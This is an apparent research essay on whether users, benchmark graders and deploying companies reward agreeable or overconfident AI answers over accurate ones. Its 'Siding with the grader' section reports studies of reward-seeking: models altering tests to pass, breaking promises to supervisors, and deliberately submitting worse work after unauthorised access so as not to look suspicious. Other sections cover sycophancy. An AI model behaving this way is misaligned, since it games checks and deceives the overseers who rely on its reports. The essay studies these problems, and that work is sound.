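Before release, the new model's results on OpenAI's standard evaluations of areas such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness looked fine, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when users'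 ratings are good.

A more basic weakness of the trial was that it judged the model by users' approval, which OpenAI had also used to help train it. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up clicks would be likely to do well.

The public backlash suggests that people don't simply enjoy flattery. Users may have rewarded individual flattering answers but disliked the chatbot that resulted. The users who rated answers may also not have been the ones who complained.

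### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

These users weren't asking for the notorious April update, which OpenAI had removed more than three months earlier, so their requests don't necessarily show that they missed being flattered. But the earlier GPT-4o wasn't very strict. Cheng and colleagues based their imagined disputes on four cases they picked because a November 2024 version had sided with someone the Reddit forum considered in the wrong.

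The users may have missed the model's warmth. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues separated warmth from endorsement by rewriting each reply in a friendlier, more personal style without changing its verdict. Endorsement raised participants' ratings of the reply's quality, but the friendlier style had no significant effect. This suggests that the users missed the agreement rather than the warmth, though the participants were reading a single reply about somebody else's quarrel.

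Someone who had talked to GPT-4o for months could have lost something that a single reply doesn't provide. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt better understood as the weeks went on, as did those talking to the neutral chatbot, though to a lesser extent. So people can grow attached to a model without being flattered by it. Others may have disliked having to switch from a familiar tool without notice. We can't tell from the protests how common each reason was, because people who were happy with the change had no reason to protest.

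### A rational reason to distrust disagreement

Users could mark down correct answers even if they cared only about the truth. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) makes this argument about newspapers. A reader who doesn't know how good a source is will reasonably think better of it when its reports fit what she already believes.

Suppose a user is 80% sure of some claim, and thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be an expert that is always right or a dud that answers at random. By her own estimate, an expert would agree with her 80% of the time and a dud 50% of the time. If the chatbot agrees, the probability that it is an expert rises from 50% to

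0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 62%.

If it disagrees, the probability falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. Her reasoning is sound, but if her belief is false, she will think less of a chatbot because it answered correctly.

The source then has a reason to slant its reports towards what its customers believe. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that this can leave everyone worse off, including the customers, whereas readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model at least get news they enjoy.

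The remedy in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model is independent evidence. Suppose our user later discovers that her claim was false. If the chatbot had told her so, she now gives it a 67% chance of being an expert. If it had agreed with her, she gives it a zero chance, because an expert never errs. Let *q* be the probability that she discovers the truth. If the chatbot knows the claim is false, its average reputation is 62(1 − *q*) when it agrees with her and 29(1 − *q*) + 67*q* when it corrects her. Correcting her is therefore better for its reputation if *q* is more than about a third.

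A less certain chatbot needs its answers checked more often. If it is only 70% sure that the claim is false, correcting her increases its expected reward only when she discovers the truth more than 55% of the time. This is a problem for forecasting, where even the best answer is often uncertain and the outcome may not be known for years.

Gentzkow and Shapiro find that competition between independently owned newspapers can also reduce bias, though it did not do so among like-minded readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model. The results differ because readers want different things in the two models. If readers want the truth, a rival that exposes a paper's error damages that paper.

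Some of the chatbot experiments fit this explanation. Cheng and colleagues' participants had more confidence in the sycophantic model's competence, and they called it objective or fair about as often as other participants said the same of the critical model. Ibrahim and colleagues' results fit less well, because people who chose the sycophantic chatbot mostly praised it for understanding them. Both motives probably matter, and they call for different remedies. Showing users a chatbot's past accuracy should help those who doubt its competence, but it would do little for those who want to feel understood.

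### Disliking the messenger

People also dislike those who bring bad news even when there is nothing to disagree about. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on this. In the first, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won $2, and a colleague read it out. According to *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019), participants who lost rated the colleague less likeable than winners did, although the colleague had no influence over the draw.

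The dislike was specific to the messenger. When people imagined hearing that a skin biopsy had found cancer, they thought less of the nurse who told them but not of another nurse who was there to book the next appointment. The dislike was stronger when the news was unexpected or seemed senseless. People also suspected the messenger's motives. In another experiment, participants bet on whether a newspaper headline would contain an odd or even number of words, and those who lost tended to think that the researcher who told them had wanted them to lose.

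People can dislike a messenger without doubting the news, so a user might accept that the 30% forecast is right and still give it a low rating. John and colleagues found that people disliked the messenger less when they knew that the messenger meant well. A chatbot could try explaining that its unwelcome estimate is meant to help the user decide. It is uncertain whether this would work, since the experiments involved human messengers, and rating an answer is not the same as liking the person who gives it.

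### When users prefer correction

The preference for agreement has limits. Sharma and colleagues wrote 266 common misconceptions as user messages and showed crowdworkers two replies to each, one persuasively agreeing and the other explaining the mistake. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, though less reliably when the misconception was hard to recognise as false. Because they didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, the experiment measured whether they could recognise a good correction and leaves open whether people welcome corrections to their own beliefs.

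More flattery doesn't reliably win more approval either. In the policy discussions, two versions of the assistant instructed to be sycophantic scored no higher than the ordinary one on respect, satisfaction or trust. The ordinary one was already agreeable, which may have left little room for higher scores. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophancy lowered trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because people saw its agreement as inauthentic or manipulative.

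In Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison, 45.4% of people preferred to continue with the neutral or the challenging chatbot rather than the sycophantic one. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely than those who picked the sycophantic one to say it gave the most objective advice. A developer that averages everyone's ratings into a single reward could give these people a more agreeable chatbot than they want.

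Gentzkow and Shapiro's argument suggests that users should mark down unwelcome answers least when mistakes show up quickly. A programmer who rejects a chatbot's warning about a bug may see the program crash a minute later, and then has good reason to trust the next warning. But a quick check helps only users who can interpret the result. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* describes an experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues, published in 2026, in which novices worked on a technical problem with a sycophantic assistant. The assistant's agreement could keep them from correcting their misconceptions, even though they had a concrete task.

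## Whether graders penalise calibrated answers

People sometimes mark down an answer because they dislike it. A program that checks answers against a key doesn't do this, but its scoring can still put answers that admit doubt at a disadvantage.

### Right-or-wrong marking

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

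The researchers put much of the blame on how people test models. Developers want high scores on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday earns the point about once in 365 tries, while admitting ignorance never earns it. A model with a chance *p* of being right averages *p* points by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing gives a higher average score however small *p* is.

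Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Both answer 60 questions correctly, and their best guess on each of the other 40 has a 30% chance of being right. One model answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses and gets about 12 of them right, so it would score about 72 and rank higher on a leaderboard, even though it also gives about 28 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which a model repairs software and the repair either passes the tests or fails. The tenth is WildBench, where a language model grades each answer from 1 to 10, but the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a passable answer containing invented facts.

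Researchers have also built benchmarks to test whether models invent facts. Kalai and colleagues think these can't solve the problem by themselves, because a model that learns to abstain still loses points on all the prominent benchmarks, even though it gains some on a few specialised ones.

A benchmark affects a model only if the developer trains the model to score better on it. But developers also use right-or-wrong marking directly as a reward during training, so guessing can earn the model reward.

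This kind of marking penalises abstaining more than admitting uncertainty. A model that writes "probably 15 June, but I'm only 30% sure" can earn the full point if the date is right, because the marker ignores the 30%. The reward therefore gives the model no reason to include that figure or make it accurate.

Marking a forecast right or wrong ignores the probability, which may be what the user wanted to know. If the restaurant founder asks whether her business will last five years and the model estimates a 30% chance, its best answer under this marking is "no". A model that estimated 5% would give the same answer and get the same score.

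### Confidence thresholds

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question and deducting points for mistakes. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The researchers' own text gives 2, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.)

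The two models in the example would then score as follows:

| Threshold | Penalty for a mistake | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 72 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 60 | 62.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 44 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −12 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −180 |

Guessing still wins at 25%, and it should, because these guesses have a 30% chance of being right.

Bettors already face a rule like this. At the standard price they stake 110 to win 100, so they risk 1.1 times what they stand to gain. A penalty of 1.1 corresponds to a threshold of 52.4%, which is the share of bets they must win to break even. Bettors who are less sure than that can decline the bet without losing anything.

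Some exams have deducted points for wrong answers too. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the American AMC mathematics competitions and, in earlier years, the SAT, AP and GRE. If each question has five options and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, answering raises a student's expected score only when they are more than 20% confident. A blind guess earns nothing on average, but a student who can rule out one option gains on average by guessing.

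Other researchers had already penalised mistakes in tests for invented facts, usually without telling the model the size of the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want questions in the main benchmarks to state how confident a model should be before it answers. Whatever the stated threshold, the model's best strategy is then to answer when its confidence exceeds that threshold and abstain otherwise. If the threshold is hidden, the best strategy depends on a number the model can't see.

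Testers can check whether a model does this by asking the same questions at several confidence thresholds. Answers it gives at 50% but withholds at 75% should be right between 50% and 75% of the time. If they are right only 35% of the time, the model is overconfident.

The researchers concede that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a mistake does, but that varies with the question and the user. Their scheme deducts as much for a trivial error as for a dangerous one. It also fits long answers poorly, because it marks a biography with one wrong date as just as wrong as one that is mostly invented.

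Thresholds are especially crude for forecasting. With a threshold of 75%, the model that gives the restaurant a 30% chance is only 70% sure of "no", so it should say "I don't know". The 30% estimate would be much more useful to the founder, so a proper scoring rule, which scores the probability itself, suits her question better.

The first developer to train its model to abstain while the major benchmarks still use right-or-wrong marking would see its score in the example drop from 72 points to 60, while its rivals kept their 72. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the people who run influential leaderboards to change the scoring. This would take them little work, since the correct answers stay the same and only the instructions and the arithmetic change.

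### Graders that can't tell a bluff from an answer

The penalty works only if the grader detects mistakes. Four of the ten benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and Kalai and colleagues warn that it may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct. Suppose it does this to 10% of wrong answers when the penalty is 3. A wrong answer then loses 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6 points on average, and the break-even confidence falls from 75% to 72%. It falls to 67% if the grader marks a quarter of wrong answers as correct, and to 50% if it marks half of them as correct.

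Accuracy falls modestly when the grader is fooled at random. But some wordings presumably fool it more often than others, and training would make those wordings more common.

Scoring answers is harder for a reward model because it usually has no answer key to check against. It learns from people's choices between answers, and people who can't verify a claim have to go partly by how it reads. In Sharma and colleagues' study, for example, crowdworkers preferred corrections less reliably when the mistake was hard to recognise. Such a rater could easily prefer "the treaty dates from 1648" to "I think it was around 1648", even if the writer of the second answer had judged the evidence better. If confident wording added half a point to the reward model's score, its formula would give the confident answer a 62% chance of being preferred to an otherwise identical hedged one.

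Confident wording could also spread even if no grader favours it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies traits that the reward doesn't target but that tend to accompany the ones it does. In a small simulation, the reward depended on each action's hidden quality, and the researchers gave some actions a trait that merely correlated with quality. During training, traits associated with high reward became more common and those associated with low reward became rarer.

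The researchers track this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population. Its main term is the covariance between the trait and the reward. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, this covariance is *a*(1 − *a*) × *g*, where *a* is the share of answers with the trait and *g* is their extra reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's formula for sycophancy has the same form.

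Confident wording could plausibly spread this way, because models should sound surer when they have better grounds. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question sound certain, and those are right 60% of the time, while the hesitant ones are right 40%. Rewarding only correct answers then gives a covariance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.05. With the training strength β at 0.1, as in the earlier example, one round of light training would make certain-sounding answers half a percentage point more common. The model could end up sounding certain more often than its knowledge justifies, even though only correct answers were rewarded.

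Training on people's preferences can make models less truthful, but Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it also reduces some kinds of falsehood, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Raters can recognise many of these and penalise them by preferring other answers, but an invented birthday is much harder to catch.

### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, encourages calibration. The model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. If a model assigns 90% probability to continuations that turn out right 70% of the time, its average loss is 0.76, treating each case as a yes or no. Assigning them 70% would lower the loss to 0.61. Training reduces the loss, so it tends to remove this sort of overconfidence.

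OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, published in 2023 and reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, compare the probabilities the model gave to options A to D on multiple-choice questions with how often those options were right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and clearly less well afterwards.

GPT-4 is far behind today's models, so the plots are mainly of historical interest. They also compare the model before and after that whole stage, so they can't separate the effect of people's preferences from the effect of other rewards.

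A right-or-wrong reward could produce the same change even if no grader prefers confident answers. Suppose the evidence makes A 60% likely and B 40% likely. A model that picks each option in proportion to its probability is right 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time. A model that always picks A is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability of saying A towards 100%, although A is still only 60% likely to be true.

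The model may still have the information it needs for an honest estimate. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that models' internal activity and their answers to questions about their own confidence help predict whether they are right. So if a model is poorly calibrated when choosing A or B, that doesn't necessarily mean it would be poorly calibrated when asked for a percentage.

Good calibration doesn't prevent invented facts either. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. If the model hasn't learned a birthday, it can give every date equal probability, which is perfectly calibrated, and then name one of them. To avoid the mistake, it has to learn to abstain, which right-or-wrong marking discourages.

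### Siding with the grader

A model can respond to a marking rule without knowing that a grader exists, for example by developing a habit of guessing. It can also work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. A model that considers rigging a software test but refrains because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it. It behaves well only while it expects the grader to be there. Meinke sometimes calls this "grader-sycophancy".

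Reward-seeking is hard to detect, because a model that serves the user and one that serves the grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models false beliefs that the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. They did this by training the models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, because a capable model might recognise a test if the beliefs were in the prompt.

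In one version of the experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model. One copy's training documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then wrote code. If the first used comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points towards the style the grader rewards.

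The two preferences have to conflict, because when the researchers tried documents about only one party, models inferred what the others wanted. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to respect the law, and used comprehensions.

The researchers checked the method on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please a particular party. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, it did less well with the version trained to please users, which seemed to favour the grader slightly.

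They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. This trend was strong on some tests and uncertain on others. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap changed much less during training, so the later versions probably had not just become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

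Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool. The model then had to either keep the promise or break it to finish the job. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
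|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it read any of the documents, so learning that the leadership demanded honesty made almost no difference. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises. The late version also responded more strongly than the early one in a second test, where the temptation was to falsify regulatory reports.

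A model like this would be an unreliable forecaster, though Højmark and colleagues didn't measure forecasts. It might report honest probabilities when it expected a Brier score, guess when it expected right-or-wrong marking, and agree with the founder about her restaurant when it expected her to rate the answer. Good calibration on a test would therefore be weak evidence of how it would answer the founder. In one transcript the researchers selected, a user asks for an odd number, but data attached to the request show that the grader rewards even ones, and the model gives an even number.

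Højmark and colleagues also describe a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This resembles the bettors who place bad bets to look unskilled.

Rewarding cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks until they learned to pass by altering the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points. The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to alter them.

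The evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from a single run of o3, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean the documents failed. Still, the simplest reading is that this sort of training can increase reward-seeking but doesn't always do so.

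The same method could improve on Shapira and colleagues' private-grader test for sycophancy, which relied on the prompt. One copy of a model could instead be given invented documents about a grader that rewards agreement, and another copy could be given documents about a grader that rewards accuracy. If only the first copy deferred to users' false beliefs, its sycophancy would depend on what it expected the grader to reward.

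### Why varied training may make it worse

Developers often correct a bad habit by varying the training. For example, an AI agent playing a video game was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right. Moving the coin exposes the mistake, because running right no longer earns the reward. Varying the training doesn't work on a model that tracks what the grader rewards, because the model will earn the reward wherever the developer puts it.

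More varied training may even help such a model. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

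A rough calculation shows why varied tasks can favour reward-seeking. Suppose a developer has enough computing for 10,000 attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets practice in 1,000 attempts if there are 10 kinds, but in only 10 attempts if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in all 10,000 attempts either way. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, similarly concludes that reward-seeking can dominate by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough, even if it is very rare at first.

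Trying to be accurate also works in many settings, provided the graders reward accuracy. If they all did, an honest model and a reward-seeking one would earn the same, however varied the settings. Reward-seeking has an advantage when graders use different rules and don't reveal them. Abstaining whenever unsure loses points under right-or-wrong marking, and always guessing loses points where mistakes carry a large penalty, so a model has to infer which rule applies to do well under both. Stating in the question how confident a model should be before answering would remove that advantage, because an honest model could do equally well by following the instructions.

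## Whether deployers penalise correct but unwelcome answers

A company that deploys an AI system has more power over it than any user. The company can rewrite the system's instructions overnight, replace the model, or ignore its predictions. Companies have only recently begun using AI forecasts, but they have long used forecasts from their own employees.

### Why employees become yes men

Employees can have a reason to agree with their manager even when the manager sincerely wants the truth. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) traces this to how firms judge work they can't measure.

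Suppose a manager asks an employee how long a project will take. She can't see how carefully he looks into it, so she makes a rough estimate of her own and pays him more the closer his answer comes to hers. If his pay falls with the square of the gap, his best answer is whatever he expects her estimate to be. This keeps him honest as long as he knows nothing about her views. If his research suggests 20 weeks, he will expect her estimate to be 20 too. But if a colleague mentions that she has 12 weeks in mind, he should move towards 12, answering 16 if he gives the rumour and his research equal weight. If he is certain of her view, he says 12, and she learns nothing from his research.

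His answer is a weighted average of the evidence and her belief, as in the drift model, although she takes no pleasure in being agreed with. She uses agreement as a test of quality because she has no better one. A company would be making the same mistake if it chose an AI model by having executives rate its answers to questions they couldn't check.

The firm could stop paying for agreement, but the employee would then have less reason to do the research. Prendergast shows that firms may accept this loss of effort to keep their employees honest. If they don't, decisions are likely to become more centralised. In *Favoritism in Organizations* (1993), Prendergast and Topel similarly expect firms to tie pay less closely to performance and to allocate rewards by bureaucratic rules, partly because checking supervisors' decisions directly would create yes men.

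An adviser may also give misleading advice because the client would reject the truth. In Che, Dessein and Kartik's *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), an adviser recommends one of several projects to a client who can also choose to do nothing. Suppose a warehouse would be worth more than a showroom, but a client told to build a warehouse would probably build nothing. The adviser may recommend the showroom, even though both would be better off with the warehouse. An AI system rewarded whenever a company followed its advice would have the same incentive.

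### Prediction markets inside companies

Some firms have run prediction markets in which employees forecast, for example, whether a product will launch on time, usually with play money and small prizes. Traders gain by being right whatever their boss thinks, so these markets can produce estimates that employees trying to please the boss would withhold.

In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013), Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the squared errors of prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries with those of the firms' own experts. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as comparing Brier scores.

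| Expert forecast | How much lower the market's squared error was | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ford's official weekly sales forecasts | 26% | 0.104 |
| Google product managers' estimates of demand | 27% | 0.00004 |
| Koch experts' ranges for economic figures | 8% | 0.002 |
| Koch experts' midpoints for economic figures | 9% | 0.002 |

The Ford comparison is the most impressive, because Ford plans its production around those forecasts, but it covers only 13 weeks and six vehicle models. Luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The evidence for Google is statistically stronger, but its product managers were only helping to divide the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges, and may not have tried as hard.

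Google's internal prediction markets overrated the chance that projects would finish on time. Employees working on a project, and their friends, were especially likely to bet on good news about it. They may have wanted to impress management, but contracts on good outcomes also traded 3 to 4 percentage points higher after a 2% rise in Google's share price, which looks more like mood than strategy. Traders with good records bet against the optimism, and it had essentially disappeared by the end of the period studied.

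Managers sometimes took bad news well. Google had failed for six straight quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and employees had bet heavily that it would fail again. "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company," an executive told a company meeting, to laughter. Management then changed its plans for the job and filled it that quarter. Ford decided against a bike carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner partly because employees bet that customers wouldn't want them.

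Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four companies where senior managers had a prediction market shut down or limited after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle, which they were not free to name. These cases are the closest parallel to a bookmaker turning away a winning bettor, but they are anonymous anecdotes, and nobody knows how many markets made similar forecasts and were allowed to continue.

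The two economists suggest several motives. An executive who expects a project to disappoint may not want anyone to measure its prospects precisely. Management may already know about the problem and not want to discourage staff. Or the forecast may be inside information, so the firm would have to disclose it to shareholders or stop employees from trading on it. Only the first two motives involve penalising a forecast because it is unwelcome.

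In Fortune's *How employees who bet can guide a company's future* (2010), Mat Fogarty of Crowdcast, a start-up that sold prediction markets to companies, explained why many clients wanted their results kept anonymous: "it may undermine the credibility of their awesome management." At one video game company, the people closest to the top had made the worst forecasts.

### Why the markets faded

Google's first market, Prophit, had a more ordinary end. It closed in 2011 after American gambling law had blocked a plan to open it to the public, according to a summary of Dan Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024). Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* adds that the founders had left and nobody knew what to do with it.

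Schwarz started a second market, Gleangen, in 2020. By the time Google publicised it, more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions, but the employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no evidence that executives paid much attention. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, blamed secrecy for the limits of the first market. The questions the company most wanted answered, such as whether an acquisition would go through, were so sensitive that anyone who saw the price would become an insider under securities law.

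In *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) reviewed the wider record and were much more confident that companies abandon these markets than about why. The economist Robin Hanson, who has long promoted prediction markets, thinks they are politically disruptive. For example, a manager running a hiring committee may want to hire an ally, and a market on who would do the job best would make that harder.

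Yagudin and colleagues give at least as much weight to mundane problems, such as clumsy software and the difficulty of writing good questions. If 20 employees earning between $50 and $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a question, it costs the firm between $1,000 and $40,000. A forecast that changes no decision isn't worth that, however accurate it is, so a manager who cancels the market for this reason is not penalising accuracy.

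If managers mainly dislike bad news about their own work, markets on outside events should last longer. Koch's markets, which dealt almost entirely with matters such as commodity prices and elections, lasted nearly five years and attracted 57 of the 58 employees invited. Schwarz drew a similar lesson from Google. In mfro's *The death and life of prediction markets at Google*, a Hacker News discussion of his article, he quotes a passage he wrote saying that forecasting a company's own progress means dealing with the "moral mazes that managers face", while forecasting competitors' progress has almost none of these problems.

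But Varian's explanation predicts the same pattern, since a market on the price of oil doesn't reveal company secrets. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need markets on internal projects that were embarrassing but not secret.

### Grok and its owner

The best-documented AI case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In 2025, Musk publicly complained about Grok's answers, and xAI repeatedly changed its system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation.

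In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this false and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". Fortune (2025) recalled his complaint when Grok's instructions changed the next month. Grok was right that right-wing violence had been deadlier. Right-wing gunmen killed 44 people in three attacks, in Pittsburgh, El Paso and Buffalo, far more than left-wing attackers killed over the whole period. Whether right-wing violence was also more frequent depends on what one counts.

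In July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. Fortune reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. Another instruction encouraged politically incorrect answers. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI withdrew some of the changes.

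Musk also disliked Grok's answer that misinformation and disinformation were the greatest threat to Western civilisation. WBUR (2025) reported that he promised to "fix that by morning", and that the answer was changed to low birth rates, a favourite concern of his. This shows how quickly an owner can change an answer, but neither answer can be marked right or wrong.

The New York Times measured the wider effect by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under xAI's past system prompts (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*). By July 11, the updates had moved more than half the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy (quoted in FlowingData, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*, 2025). About a third had moved to the left,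 mostly on social issues such as abortion.

Replaying old instructions is a good way to isolate their effect, but the questions came from a survey of ideology, so the test measured political direction. An answer can become more or less accurate whichever way it shifts politically. The Times therefore has good evidence that xAI changed Grok's politics, sometimes straight after its owner complained, but no evidence on whether Grok became worse at answering factual questions.

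The Decoder also mentions a separate version for businesses, "Unprompted Grok". A company that steered its public chatbot while selling an unsteered one to paying clients would resemble a soft bookmaker, which offers different customers different terms. The Times's results don't show that xAI intended this.

### xAI's explanations

xAI describes Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking", and has disowned several of the changes. In February 2025, users found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) covers the episode. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. In the same week Grok had named Trump when asked who in America deserved the death penalty, and xAI stopped it from answering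 such questions. That was a reasonable correction, since no fact was at stake.

In unrelated conversations in May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk has promoted. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised to publish its system prompts, according to NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update*. Publishing them made later changes much easier to trace, but outsiders can't check who made the unauthorised ones.

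In July, users noticed that Grok 4 often searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, although it had not been instructed to. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), when the model was asked "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said in order to agree with them. Prendergast's employee behaves in much the same way when he hears a rumour about his manager's estimate.

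xAI treated this as a fault. It said that copying its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", as The Decoder (2025) reported, and told Grok to rely on its own independent analysis. So the company sometimes pushed Grok towards its owner's views and sometimes away from them. It also said that Grok, when asked for its surname, had searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. That could explain why Grok repeated the name, but the meme existed only because Grok had already used it.

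### Governments

Governments also press developers to change what their models tell people. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In February 2024, Google's Gemini told a user that some experts had described policies of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as fascist. This was true, but an Indian minister said the answer broke the law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue.

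Missouri's Republican attorney general demanded information from four AI companies in July 2025 because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, which is a matter of judgement. The same month, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order's effect depends largely on who decides what is neutral, because a developer could lose a contract over a correct answer that an agency considered ideological.

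Officials also complain about answers that are false. In August 2024, five state election chiefs, four of them Democrats, wrote to Musk because Grok had given users wrong information about ballot deadlines. X then had the chatbot direct people to an official voting website. A count of official complaints would therefore be a poor measure of how often governments penalise accuracy.

### Companies that pay for mistakes

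A company has less reason to punish an unwelcome answer if wrong answers cost it money. Suppose an insurer's sales staff want to price cover for a $200,000 house as if it had a 1% chance of being destroyed by a flood each year, but a model estimates the chance at 2%. If the model is right, ignoring it costs the insurer an average of $2,000 a year on each such house.

A salesperson on commission might still prefer the 1%, because the lower price is easier to sell. A software manager with a deadline may resent a model that keeps finding bugs, even though missed bugs will cost the firm money. Whether these companies penalise accuracy depends on who inside them controls the model, and whether that person loses out when it makes a mistake.

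Firms do buy forecasts where errors are expensive, though they may still overrule the ones they dislike. Yagudin and colleagues wrote their report for Upstart, an AI lending company, which needs to predict who will repay. They advised Upstart against a general internal prediction market but noted that software for narrow predictions, such as sales, staff turnover or project schedules, sells well. One sales-forecasting company, People.ai, had raised $100 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion.

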